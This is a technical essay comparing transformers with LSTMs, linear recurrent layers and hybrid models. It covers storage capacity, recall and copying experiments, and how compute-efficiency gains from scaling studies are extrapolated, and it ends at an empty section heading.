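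Recurrent networks can store as much per parameter as transformers. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* that several recurrent designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average. Their tasks differed from those used to measure transformers, so this doesn't show that recurrent networks store more.

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares transformers on the biography test with three linear recurrent designs: Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention. Allen-Zhu added "Canon layers" to all of them, which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. The linear recurrent models stored about 40% more per parameter than the transformers. The test presented each fact 100 times, so it mostly measures how fast each design learns, and Allen-Zhu notes that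 longer training shrinks such differences. Still, high capacity looks like a general property of trained networks, and transformers have no advantage in it.

A model with a high capacity per parameter can also take a lot of compute to fill. Morris and colleagues' full training schedule for the 6.86-million-parameter model took about $5.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula, more than Vaswani and colleagues used for their smaller translation model. The model stored about 3 megabytes. Morris and colleagues deliberately trained until it was full, so a shorter run might have stored most of this with far less compute.

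The two measures can differ widely for mixture-of-experts models. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, after 1,000 presentations, a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary transformer, although it used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. But in Allen-Zhu's later experiments, with 100 presentations, such a model could acquire ten times less knowledge than an ordinary one.

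### A recall example worked by hand

Recall concerns what a model has just read, rather than what it learned in training and stored in its parameters. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates recall with a text that contains the phrase "Hakuna Matata", goes on to mention Tim Rice, and then reaches the word "Hakuna" again. The model should predict "Matata" next.

A transformer can do this with two attention layers. The first copies information about each word into the vector of the word after it, so the vector for "Matata" includes the tag "after Hakuna", and the vector for "Rice" includes "after Tim". In the second layer, the query from the latest "Hakuna" matches the tag "after Hakuna" most closely. If the two tags partly overlap, "Matata" might get a scaled score of 10 and "Rice" a score of 6, which softmax turns into weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

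A simple linear recurrent layer instead adds both pairs to one memory matrix:

$$S = v_M k_H^T + v_R k_T^T$$

Here $v_M$ and $v_R$ are the values for "Matata" and "Rice", and $k_H$ and $k_T$ are keys of length 1 for "Hakuna" and "Tim". If the keys overlap by the same proportion as before, so that $k_H^T k_T = 0.6$, then looking up "Hakuna" gives $S k_H = v_M + 0.6\,v_R$, which is the value for "Matata" plus 0.6 times the value for "Rice".

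Gated DeltaNet is designed to limit such interference by subtracting from each new value whatever the memory already returns for that key. At full strength it writes $v_R - 0.6\,v_M$ under "Tim", so a later lookup of "Tim" returns exactly $v_R$. But the correction damages the older pair, so looking up "Hakuna" gives $0.64\,v_M + 0.6\,v_R$.

| Layer | Amount of "Matata" in the answer | Amount of "Rice" in the answer |
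|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Simple linear recurrent layer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.64 | 0.6 |

The numbers are invented. Training can reduce the problem by making keys overlap less or by making the layer write unimportant words more weakly. But a recurrent layer has to set each word's key and write strength as it processes the text, before later text determines what it will need to look up.

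### Copying random strings

To copy a random string, a model has to look up each letter. It can do this by finding where the last few letters occurred earlier and outputting the letter that came next. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a two-layer transformer can work this way. If the model matches the last $n$ letters, the method fails only if the string repeats a sequence of $n$ letters. For a random string of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ letters, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. With 300 letters and an alphabet of 26, matching five letters at a time fails on fewer than 1% of strings. The trained transformers seem to have learned a similar method, because they failed on strings with long repeated passages.

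Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformer needed about 100 times fewer examples than the Mamba model and, because the models were about the same size, roughly 100 times less compute. An LSTM never learned to copy 300 letters, but it had only 40 million parameters because Jelassi and colleagues couldn't get larger ones to train.

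A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each. Mamba therefore had room for the string but was slow to learn to store it in a usable form.

Transformers also learned a more general method of copying. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, all the models copied strings of that length perfectly. On longer strings, up to 1,000 letters, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined more gradually.

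### How much recall matters in real text

Arora and colleagues measured how much of the difference between language models comes from recall. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. The main alternatives to the transformer were gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance instead of content.

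They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of words that had already appeared in the same text but was rare in the training data. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens. The results below are perplexities ($e$ raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
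| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

On recall tokens, Hyena's loss was higher than the transformer's by $\ln(5.00/2.16) = 0.84$. These tokens make up 6.4% of the total, so this adds 0.054 to Hyena's average loss. The two models' average losses differ by $\ln(11.60/11.01) = 0.052$, so recall accounts for the whole gap. Hyena did slightly better on other tokens, perhaps because it was larger. Across the gated convolutions, recall explained an average of 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion on recall tokens, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43.

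Earlier tests on invented data had missed this weakness. They required only one lookup per text, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, and gated convolutions solved them perfectly. Arora and colleagues designed a harder version with several lookups at varying distances and a larger vocabulary, which reproduced the gap. They also found that adding attention only at repeated word pairs closed 97.4% of the gap in language modelling, so a small amount of well-placed attention accounted for nearly all of the transformer's advantage over these models.

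### Recall in newer recurrent layers and hybrids

Newer linear recurrent layers can keep or discard information based on its content, which gated convolutions with fixed weights can't do. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested whether this solves the problem. He trained transformers and the same three linear recurrent designs from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, on at least a trillion tokens. He tested them by scattering five people's birth years among unrelated Wikipedia text and asking for one of the years.

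With no unrelated text, every model answered at least 99% of questions correctly. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers still scored above 99%, while the linear recurrent models with 8 billion parameters scored 95% to 98% and the weakest of the smaller linear recurrent models scored 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear recurrent model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, and both transformers of that size scored more than 97%. Each recurrent layer in these models can store about a million numbers, far more than five birth years require. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training or better data would fix the problem.

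Models can pass the popular needle-in-a-haystack test despite this weakness. In that test, a model must find one odd sentence, such as one giving a "special magic number", in unrelated text. At 500 tokens, all of Allen-Zhu's models scored above 99%. He suggests that the odd sentence stands out enough that a recurrent layer learns to keep it, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail.

Hybrid models can recall well, but mostly because they still contain attention. In *Balancing Memory Pathways* (October 2026), Lee, Singh and colleagues examined two hybrids, including Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers and 8 attention layers. The researchers gave it long documents followed by questions, and blocked either the attention layers or the recurrent layers from carrying information from document to question. The model answered 30.2% of questions correctly with neither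 blocked, 20.2% with only attention carrying information, and 5.1% with only the recurrent layers doing so.

Fine-tuning on question answering increased the imbalance. Accuracy rose to 34.6% with both routes and to 25.0% with attention alone, but stayed at about 5% with the recurrent layers alone. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that sometimes blocked attention to the document, so the model had to use its recurrent memory. With the same total training compute, this raised average accuracy by 3.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the recurrent route's weakness therefore comes from training, which does little to improve the use of recurrent memory when the model can rely on attention.

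### From invented tasks to ordinary text

Copying and recall tests measure one skill, and a model can be bad at it but good at predicting text overall. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers, both trained on the Pile. The transformers were much better at finding a number in a phone book given in the prompt, but the Mamba models had lower perplexity on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found a similar split within Qwen3.5. On a retrieval task, disabling attention raised the loss by 5.3, while disabling the recurrent layers raised it by 1.5. On the text of books, disabling attention raised the loss by only 1.3, while disabling the recurrent layers raised it by 3.7.

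Storage tests also differ from ordinary training because random data contains no patterns to learn. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size that trained on about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. Such a model has to learn general patterns and can retain only some of the details. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where each fact was presented 100 times, mixing the biographies with seven times as much useless text cut the number of facts stored by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

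An advantage on simple lookup also need not extend to harder problems. Allen-Zhu calls copying and recall "shallow" tasks because small models with few layers can solve them. When he trained models on invented chains of links in 2025, transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as linear recurrent models could. But his 2026 models, which were trained on web text, mostly failed at a chain of two links. He told the models three people's birth years, then said that three more people were each born in the same year as someone in the first group, and asked when one of the added people was born. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

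## Training experiments: transformers against LSTMs

Researchers can measure how much compute the transformer saves on ordinary text by training transformers and LSTMs on the same data and comparing how fast their losses fall. This is more direct than tests on invented data, which can't show the size of that saving.

### Early results on text and speech

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they predicted later tokens worse. This fits the recall experiments, since a model has little to look up near the start of the context and more later on.

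Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models' predictions improve faster as the preceding text gets longer. If LSTMs make less use of earlier text, the transformer's advantage should grow with model size. But they compared the two architectures by parameter count, so their results don't show how much extra compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer.

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared transformers and LSTMs by compute, though on speech. They worked on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and had 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. They split the audio into 100 frames per second, each a list of 64 numbers, and trained models to reproduce the current frame and predict the next nine. The loss was the absolute error of these predictions.

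For each compute budget, Droppo and Elibol found the lowest loss that any LSTM reached and the lowest that any transformer reached. Both curves approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306. The excess above this level fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes 63.5 times as much compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times as much with transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to become more efficient as models grew.

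The paper describes only one learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Transformers and LSTMs may need different schedules, so tuning could explain some of the difference between their results.

### Why a steeper slope makes the gain grow

Suppose an LSTM trained with compute $C$ has an excess loss of $aC^{-\alpha}$, and a transformer trained with compute $C$ has an excess loss of $bC^{-\beta}$. To match the LSTM, the transformer needs the compute $C'$ for which

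$$b\,C'^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is $C/C'$:

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The ratio of the two exponents determines how fast the gain grows. For speech, $1 - 0.167/0.197 = 0.152$, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by $10^{0.152}$, or about 1.4. Starting from the point where the two designs are equally efficient, a million times more compute would raise the gain to about 8. The formula holds only if both designs have the same floor.

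### Gundlach and colleagues' experiment on text

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain also grows in language models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. They used 40 training tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

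The experiment included a modern transformer, with refinements that became standard after 2017, and an early-style transformer that reverses four of them. The LSTM has a single layer and mostly follows a 2017 recipe by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, which Gundlach and colleagues regard as strong pre-transformer practice.

The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, in short runs that used 5% of the recommended number of tokens. They estimated the best rate at each width and then fitted a formula for how it changes with model size.

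Finally, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. The last two columns of this table give the losses that follow from their fitted curves:

| Model | Exponent | Coefficient | Loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP | Loss at $10^{17}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 4.70 | 4.16 |
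| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 5.26 | 4.78 |

Both transformers reach a lower loss with $10^{16}$ FLOP than the LSTM does with ten times as much. Gundlach and colleagues report that the modern transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an excess loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and 29 times as efficient at an excess loss of 2.5. With these exponents, $1 - 0.067/0.093 = 0.28$, so each tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute multiplies the efficiency gain by about 1.9, a faster increase than for speech.

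Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. This is close to the earlier estimates Gundlach and colleagues cite, one of 60 and another of 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ FLOP.

When the gain depends on scale, it also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The smaller translation model that Vaswani and colleagues built in 2017 took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 90 times that much to match an early-style transformer trained with this budget. But if the LSTM has this budget instead, the transformer can match it with about a thirtieth as much. The figure of 77 therefore seems to refer to the transformer's compute, although Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain in terms of the older method's compute.

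Many commentaries quote earlier versions of these results. Epoch AI's newsletter gives gains of 6.3× and 26× at small scales. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, gives 91× at 2017 compute levels. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, puts the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930×, while the current version puts it at 3,360×. The small-scale gains changed little between versions, but the extrapolated total fell by about half. A slight change in a fitted slope can have this effect because extrapolation magnifies it.

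### How much later refinements add

The steeper slope seems to come from the basic transformer design rather than later refinements. The early-style transformer has an exponent of 0.089 and the modern one has 0.093, so the modern version's gain over the early one grows by only about 10% with each tenfold rise in compute, and would less than double over a millionfold rise. Gundlach and colleagues also trained transformers with an older optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and found almost the same slope.

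They measured individual refinements by removing them one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Refinement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each attention or feed-forward step, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44 |
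| SwiGLU function in the feed-forward layers instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling method (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Reversing the refinements that separate the modern transformer from the early-style one reduced compute efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. In the comparison with the LSTM, the measured gain was 7.9, while multiplying all the separate gains predicts 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern transformer work well together, so replacing one with an older part reduces efficiency more than it would in a model made of older parts.

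Multiplication overestimates the gain by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, so the error seems to lie in the refinements. The switch from the LSTM to the early-style transformer seems to account for a factor of about 6 in the total gain of 7.9. However, this breakdown depends on the method. The 7.9 and 1.33 come from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead, the modern transformer's gain is 5.9 over the LSTM and 2.7 over the early-style transformer, so the switch would account for a factor of only about 2.2 at this scale.

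An estimate of algorithmic progress that adds up the published gains of separate inventions can therefore be too high, even if every individual measurement is correct. It can also be too low at large scale if it includes the transformer's gain as measured in a small model.

### How far the measurements reach

The largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$ FLOP and the largest transformer run about $2 \times 10^{17}$, according to the $6ND$ formula. The fits start at $10^{16}$ FLOP, so they estimate the slopes from little more than a tenfold range of compute.

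Even the two gains at small scale seem to involve some extrapolation. The fitted transformer curve reaches a loss of 5.3 at about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, which is below the range of the fit. This may be why the figure of 7.9 is higher than the 5.9 from individual runs. The fitted LSTM curve reaches an excess loss of 2.5 only at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. At $10^{17}$ FLOP, where there are LSTM runs to compare, the curves give a gain of about 14.

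The figure for 2017 requires a much longer extrapolation. To match an early-style transformer trained with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, the LSTM would need about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 3,000 times the compute used to train the largest LSTM in the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues then extend the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to estimate gains for 2023.

Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the dependence on scale could itself change with scale, so a trend that is straight over a short range might later bend in either direction. The newsletter's writer got the impression from talking with Gundlach that the experiments were small because the project was short of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

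Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small compared with those in recent scaling studies, but say their experiments are only slightly smaller than those in the papers that first explored many of these techniques, including the LSTM study by Melis and colleagues. The comparison is therefore relevant to the choice researchers faced in 2017, but that doesn't make it safer to extrapolate the results to much larger models.

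Small models can still show how language models scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reproduced the basic scaling behaviour of language models with a two-layer transformer that read only 100 tokens at a time. It also found that the fitted exponents depend on whether the parameter count includes the embedding table, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. This choice explains much of the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and Chinchilla, a 2022 study that recommended smaller models and more training data.

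Embeddings make up an unusually large share of the parameters in Gundlach and colleagues' models. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the largest LSTM has a width of 384, so its embedding table has $50{,}257 \times 384$, or 19.3 million, parameters. The recurrent layer has about 1.2 million of the LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. In the largest transformer, the embedding table has 12.9 million parameters and the layers have about 16 million.

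The LSTM therefore uses most of its arithmetic to score possible next tokens and very little to process the text. The recurrent layer grows with the square of the LSTM's width, while the table grows only in proportion to the width. In a much larger LSTM, the recurrent layer would account for most of the arithmetic, and the loss might fall with a different slope. The transformer's division of arithmetic also changes with size, so it is unclear whether the measured slopes overstate or understate its advantage.

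### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether using a single layer handicapped their LSTMs, since large neural networks usually have many. The two-layer LSTMs they trained did worse at every scale and had a shallower slope. Droppo and Elibol's results also support using one layer for small models. Their LSTMs worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which would mean one or two layers at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues used. But the same ratio gives eight layers at a width of 2,048, so a curve fitted to single-layer models may not describe what a large LSTM could do.

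Poor training could also explain the two-layer result. A second layer would add only about 6% to the parameters of the largest LSTM, so the added parameters can't account for much of a difference in efficiency. Either the extra layer helps little at this size, or the tuning was too poor to show its benefits.

Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They concede that thorough tuning at every size might even improve the LSTM's slope. As an example of how much settings can matter, they note that researchers long considered the SGD optimizer inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a later study found settings that left only a small difference.

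The experiments departed from the 2017 recipe where it clearly hurt the LSTM. The recipe uses dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. On a large dataset dropout is unnecessary, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another published study found with the same vocabulary and similar data. The LSTM results have no comparable check, so training problems are more likely to have gone unnoticed there. The power law also fits the LSTM's losses slightly less well than the transformer's.

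Another setting may have held the LSTM back by making it slower to learn which details to keep for later. Following the 2017 recipe, the training procedure traced each LSTM error back through at most 32 tokens when it adjusted the parameters, whereas the transformer could learn connections across all 128 tokens of a sequence.

But the short sequences may also have reduced the transformer's lead. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind in the later part of a 1,024-token context, and 128-token sequences leave out most of that part. Longer sequences would have required more arithmetic for attention, though.

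### Sensitivity to the slope and the floor

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the 0.026 difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents. They made this difference 25% smaller and 25% larger while keeping the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 in the main analysis.

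They also changed the exponents without keeping those losses fixed, and the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This range is less informative than the first, because the altered curves no longer match the losses in the experiment. But even in the first range, the highest value is 74 times the lowest.

A 25% change in the difference is much larger than the statistical error of the fits, since the 95% confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent is only ±0.001. But that interval measures how precisely the curve fits these runs. It doesn't account for better tuning, different data or a bend in the curve at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning and data to matter more than fitting errors.

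The finding that the transformer's gain grows with compute is more robust than the estimate of how fast it grows. If a higher LSTM exponent made the difference in exponents 25% smaller, each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute would still multiply the gain by about 1.8, compared with 2.4 in the main fit. The gain would be constant only if better training raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.093, matching the transformer's.

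The result also depends on the floor of 1.9, because none of the models came close to it. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor instead of fixing it, they got a value near 1.9 for all three designs. Other studies of web text have found values between about 1.7 and 2.0. Varying the floor from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the slopes relatively little and the total gain even less.

The formula for $f(C)$ helps explain this. A lower floor reduces both exponents, but the growth of the gain depends on their ratio. Subtracting a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.9 from the losses at $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP in the table of fitted curves gives exponents of about 0.061 for the LSTM and 0.083 for the transformer. The ratio changes only from 0.72 to 0.73. With a floor of 2.2, the ratio is 0.70.

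This test changes the floor for both designs together, so it can't show whether an LSTM would level off at a higher loss than a transformer. Droppo and Elibol found the same floor for both in speech, but the LSTMs trained on text stopped at losses of about 4.8, too far above 1.9 to tell whether the floors also match in text. If LSTMs have a higher floor, the gain at large scale is even greater than the extrapolation suggests.

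### Evidence from larger recurrent models

Training larger LSTMs would be the best test of the extrapolation. *ParaRNN* (2025) comes close. It adapts LSTMs to train on many tokens in parallel and compares models with 400 million to 7 billion parameters. At the smallest size, after training on 10.5 billion tokens, the adapted LSTM had a perplexity of 18.40 and the transformer 17.00, a difference in loss of $\ln(18.40/17.00) = 0.08$.

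Each of these runs took about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula. At that compute, a plain LSTM's loss is 0.64 higher than a modern transformer's on Gundlach and colleagues' curves, eight times the difference in *ParaRNN*. The two differences are not strictly comparable because the data and training methods differ, but the adapted LSTM clearly did much better than the extrapolation for a plain one would suggest.

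*ParaRNN* also reports that the relative gaps between architectures stayed stable as the models grew. A stable difference in loss is compatible with a growing compute-equivalent gain, because the same improvement in loss takes more and more compute as the loss curves flatten. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, moving from the smallest of *ParaRNN*'s compute budgets to the largest, about $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, reduces the difference in loss from 0.64 to 0.57, while the transformer's gain grows about eightfold. If the gain grew in *ParaRNN* too, it would have started from a much lower level.

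The results for adapted LSTMs show that the large extrapolated gains depend on using an old baseline. They can't show whether the curve for plain LSTMs continues in a straight line, because the adapted design is different. Gundlach and colleagues excluded later variants because they wanted to know what the field gained by replacing the LSTM of the 2010s. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the xLSTM, one of the excluded variants, reaches a lower loss than transformers for the same training compute.

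## Training experiments: transformers against newer architectures

Linear recurrent layers compete better with the transformer than the LSTM did, because they can process many tokens at once during training. If attention is unusually efficient, the transformer should still have a large lead over them, and this lead should grow with compute, as its lead over the LSTM apparently does.

In these experiments, the best linear recurrent and hybrid designs need about as much compute as a transformer to reach a given loss, or somewhat less. In two earlier studies from 2024, which *xLSTM Scaling Laws* cites, linear-time designs performed about as well as transformers and hybrids performed better.

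### How Gated DeltaNet updates its memory

The standard version of Gated DeltaNet lacks the factor of 2 that lets Olmo Hybrid's layers make swaps. Each token changes its memory matrix $S$ by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the token's vector, as it does the query, key and value. It erases a share $\beta_t$ of what the memory holds under the key and fades the whole memory by the factor $\alpha_t$. Then it writes the same share of the new value under the key and multiplies the memory by the query to get its output for that token.

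Suppose a text states that a shop has 4 chairs and 6 tables. The memory stores 4 under the key for "chairs" and 6 under a perpendicular key for "tables". Real values are lists of numbers, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Later, the text states that the shop has 10 chairs. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the entry for chairs becomes $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6.8$, a blend of old and new, and the entry for tables fades to 5.4. With $\beta = 1$, the entry for chairs would be exactly 10. Mamba-2 has no erasing step, so with the same fading it would add 10 to the faded old value of 3.6 and store 13.6.

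These updates can run in parallel because the new memory is always the old memory times one matrix plus another:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t$$

$A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the token's vector but not on what the memory contains, so two successive updates combine into a single update of the same form. With plain numbers, "multiply by 0.9 and add 5" followed by "multiply by 0.5 and add 2" is the same as "multiply by 0.45 and add 4.5". One processor can combine the updates for tokens 1 to 100 while another combines those for tokens 101 to 200, and neither needs the contents of the memory. In an LSTM, the gates at token 101 depend on the output at token 100, so a processor can't compute the update for token 101 until it has that output.

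### How a hybrid interleaves recurrence with attention

In Olmo Hybrid, every fourth layer is an attention layer, which can access any earlier token directly. The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers. Each layer also has an ordinary feed-forward network.

The recurrent layers need less arithmetic than attention layers on long texts. By Merrill and colleagues' formulas, the part of an attention layer's computation that grows with the text takes $4{,}096 \times 8{,}192$, or 34 million, multiply-and-add steps per token when the text is 8,192 tokens long and the vectors have 4,096 numbers. Updating and reading Olmo Hybrid's recurrent memory token by token takes $3 \times 30 \times 96 \times 192$, or 1.7 million, steps per token at any text length. The two counts are equal at about 400 tokens.

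Merrill and colleagues tried other combinations before choosing this one. The table shows the average number of bits per byte that their models needed to encode answers to maths, code and general questions, so lower is better.

| Design | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.677 |
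| Hybrid, 3 Mamba-2 layers to 1 attention layer | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid, 1 Gated DeltaNet layer to 1 attention layer | 1.093 | 0.804 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid, 3 to 1 | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, 7 to 1 | 1.082 | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The sizes are nominal, and the hybrids can be considerably larger than their labels. The 3-to-1 hybrid labelled 760 million, for example, has over 930 million parameters. Small differences within a column therefore mean little, but the type of recurrent layer clearly matters more than the exact share of attention. Mamba-2 was slightly ahead of the transformer at the smallest size and well behind at the largest, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have overrated it. Its hybrid also lost its lead at 1 billion parameters. The Gated DeltaNet models beat the transformer at nearly every size, even without attention, although their lead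 in bits per byte was much smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 60 million.

### The xLSTM against the transformer

*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, published in October 2025, covers the widest range of compute. Its xLSTMs use only linear recurrent layers called mLSTM, with no attention. The researchers trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Each run used $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The largest used several hundred thousand times as much compute as the largest run in Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiment.

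The transformers follow the design of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length, the usual $6ND$ formula would leave out much of the computation in attention, so the researchers counted all of each design's operations. With compute measured this way, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute they tested.

They then fitted a power law to the losses for each ratio of training tokens to parameters and found nearly the same exponents for both designs. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent is 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. At 110, the exponents are 0.047 and 0.046. Neither changes much even at 550, far above the ratio that makes the best use of training compute.

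These fits don't subtract an irreducible loss. Fitted the same way, Gundlach and colleagues' curves between $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP have exponents of about 0.053 for the transformer and 0.042 for the old LSTM, which is about a fifth lower. The xLSTM's exponent is only 2% to 6% lower than the transformer's. Taken literally, even this small difference means the xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain over the transformer shrinks by 5% to 14% with each tenfold increase in compute. The differences may be too small to be meaningful, but they are no reason to expect the xLSTM to pull further ahead.

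The xLSTM's lead seems to come from needing less arithmetic for a model of a given size rather than from learning better. When the researchers picked the best model size for each compute budget, the xLSTMs and the transformers fell close to a single line relating size to loss. They also trained on similar numbers of tokens. The best xLSTM for a given budget was larger because it used less compute to move information between tokens, which left more for parameters.

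If so, the xLSTM's advantage should depend on sequence length, and it does. The researchers repeated the fixed-budget runs with 2,048 and 16,384 tokens per sequence. As sequences got longer, the best transformer for each budget became much smaller and trained on fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size. The xLSTM was ahead at both of these lengths and at the original one, with its largest lead at the longest.

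A rough calculation suggests why the transformer might catch up as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the compute $6ND$ leaves out to the compute it includes is the text length divided by 12 times the vector length. At 8,192 tokens, that ratio is 43% for vectors of 1,600 numbers and 17% for vectors of 4,096. If models get wider while texts stay the same length, attention takes a smaller share of the compute, so replacing it with a less compute-intensive substitute saves a smaller share.

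The result also depends on which transformer the xLSTM is compared with. The Llama 2 design uses full attention in every layer, whereas many newer transformers restrict most of their layers to a sliding window, which removes some of the computation that the xLSTM avoids. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since some of them designed the xLSTM, and the team trained both designs with a recipe it had developed for its own 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. As a check, they compared how fast the transformer's best size grows with compute against an independent study. Their exponent of 0.575 is close to that study's 0.571, which makes a serious fault in the transformer runs less likely, but better settings might still lower the transformer's loss.

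Models with equal loss can also differ in ability, as the tests of recall on invented data suggest. Merrill and colleagues compared their transformer, Olmo 3, with Falcon Mamba, a released 7-billion-parameter model without attention that took about as much compute to train. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining information in long texts, Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000, while Olmo 3 scored 94.9 and 78.3. This difference is consistent with the recall experiments, but the architecture may not explain all of it, because the models had different training data and only Olmo 3 is known to have had a special stage of training on long texts.

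### Scaling runs for the hybrid

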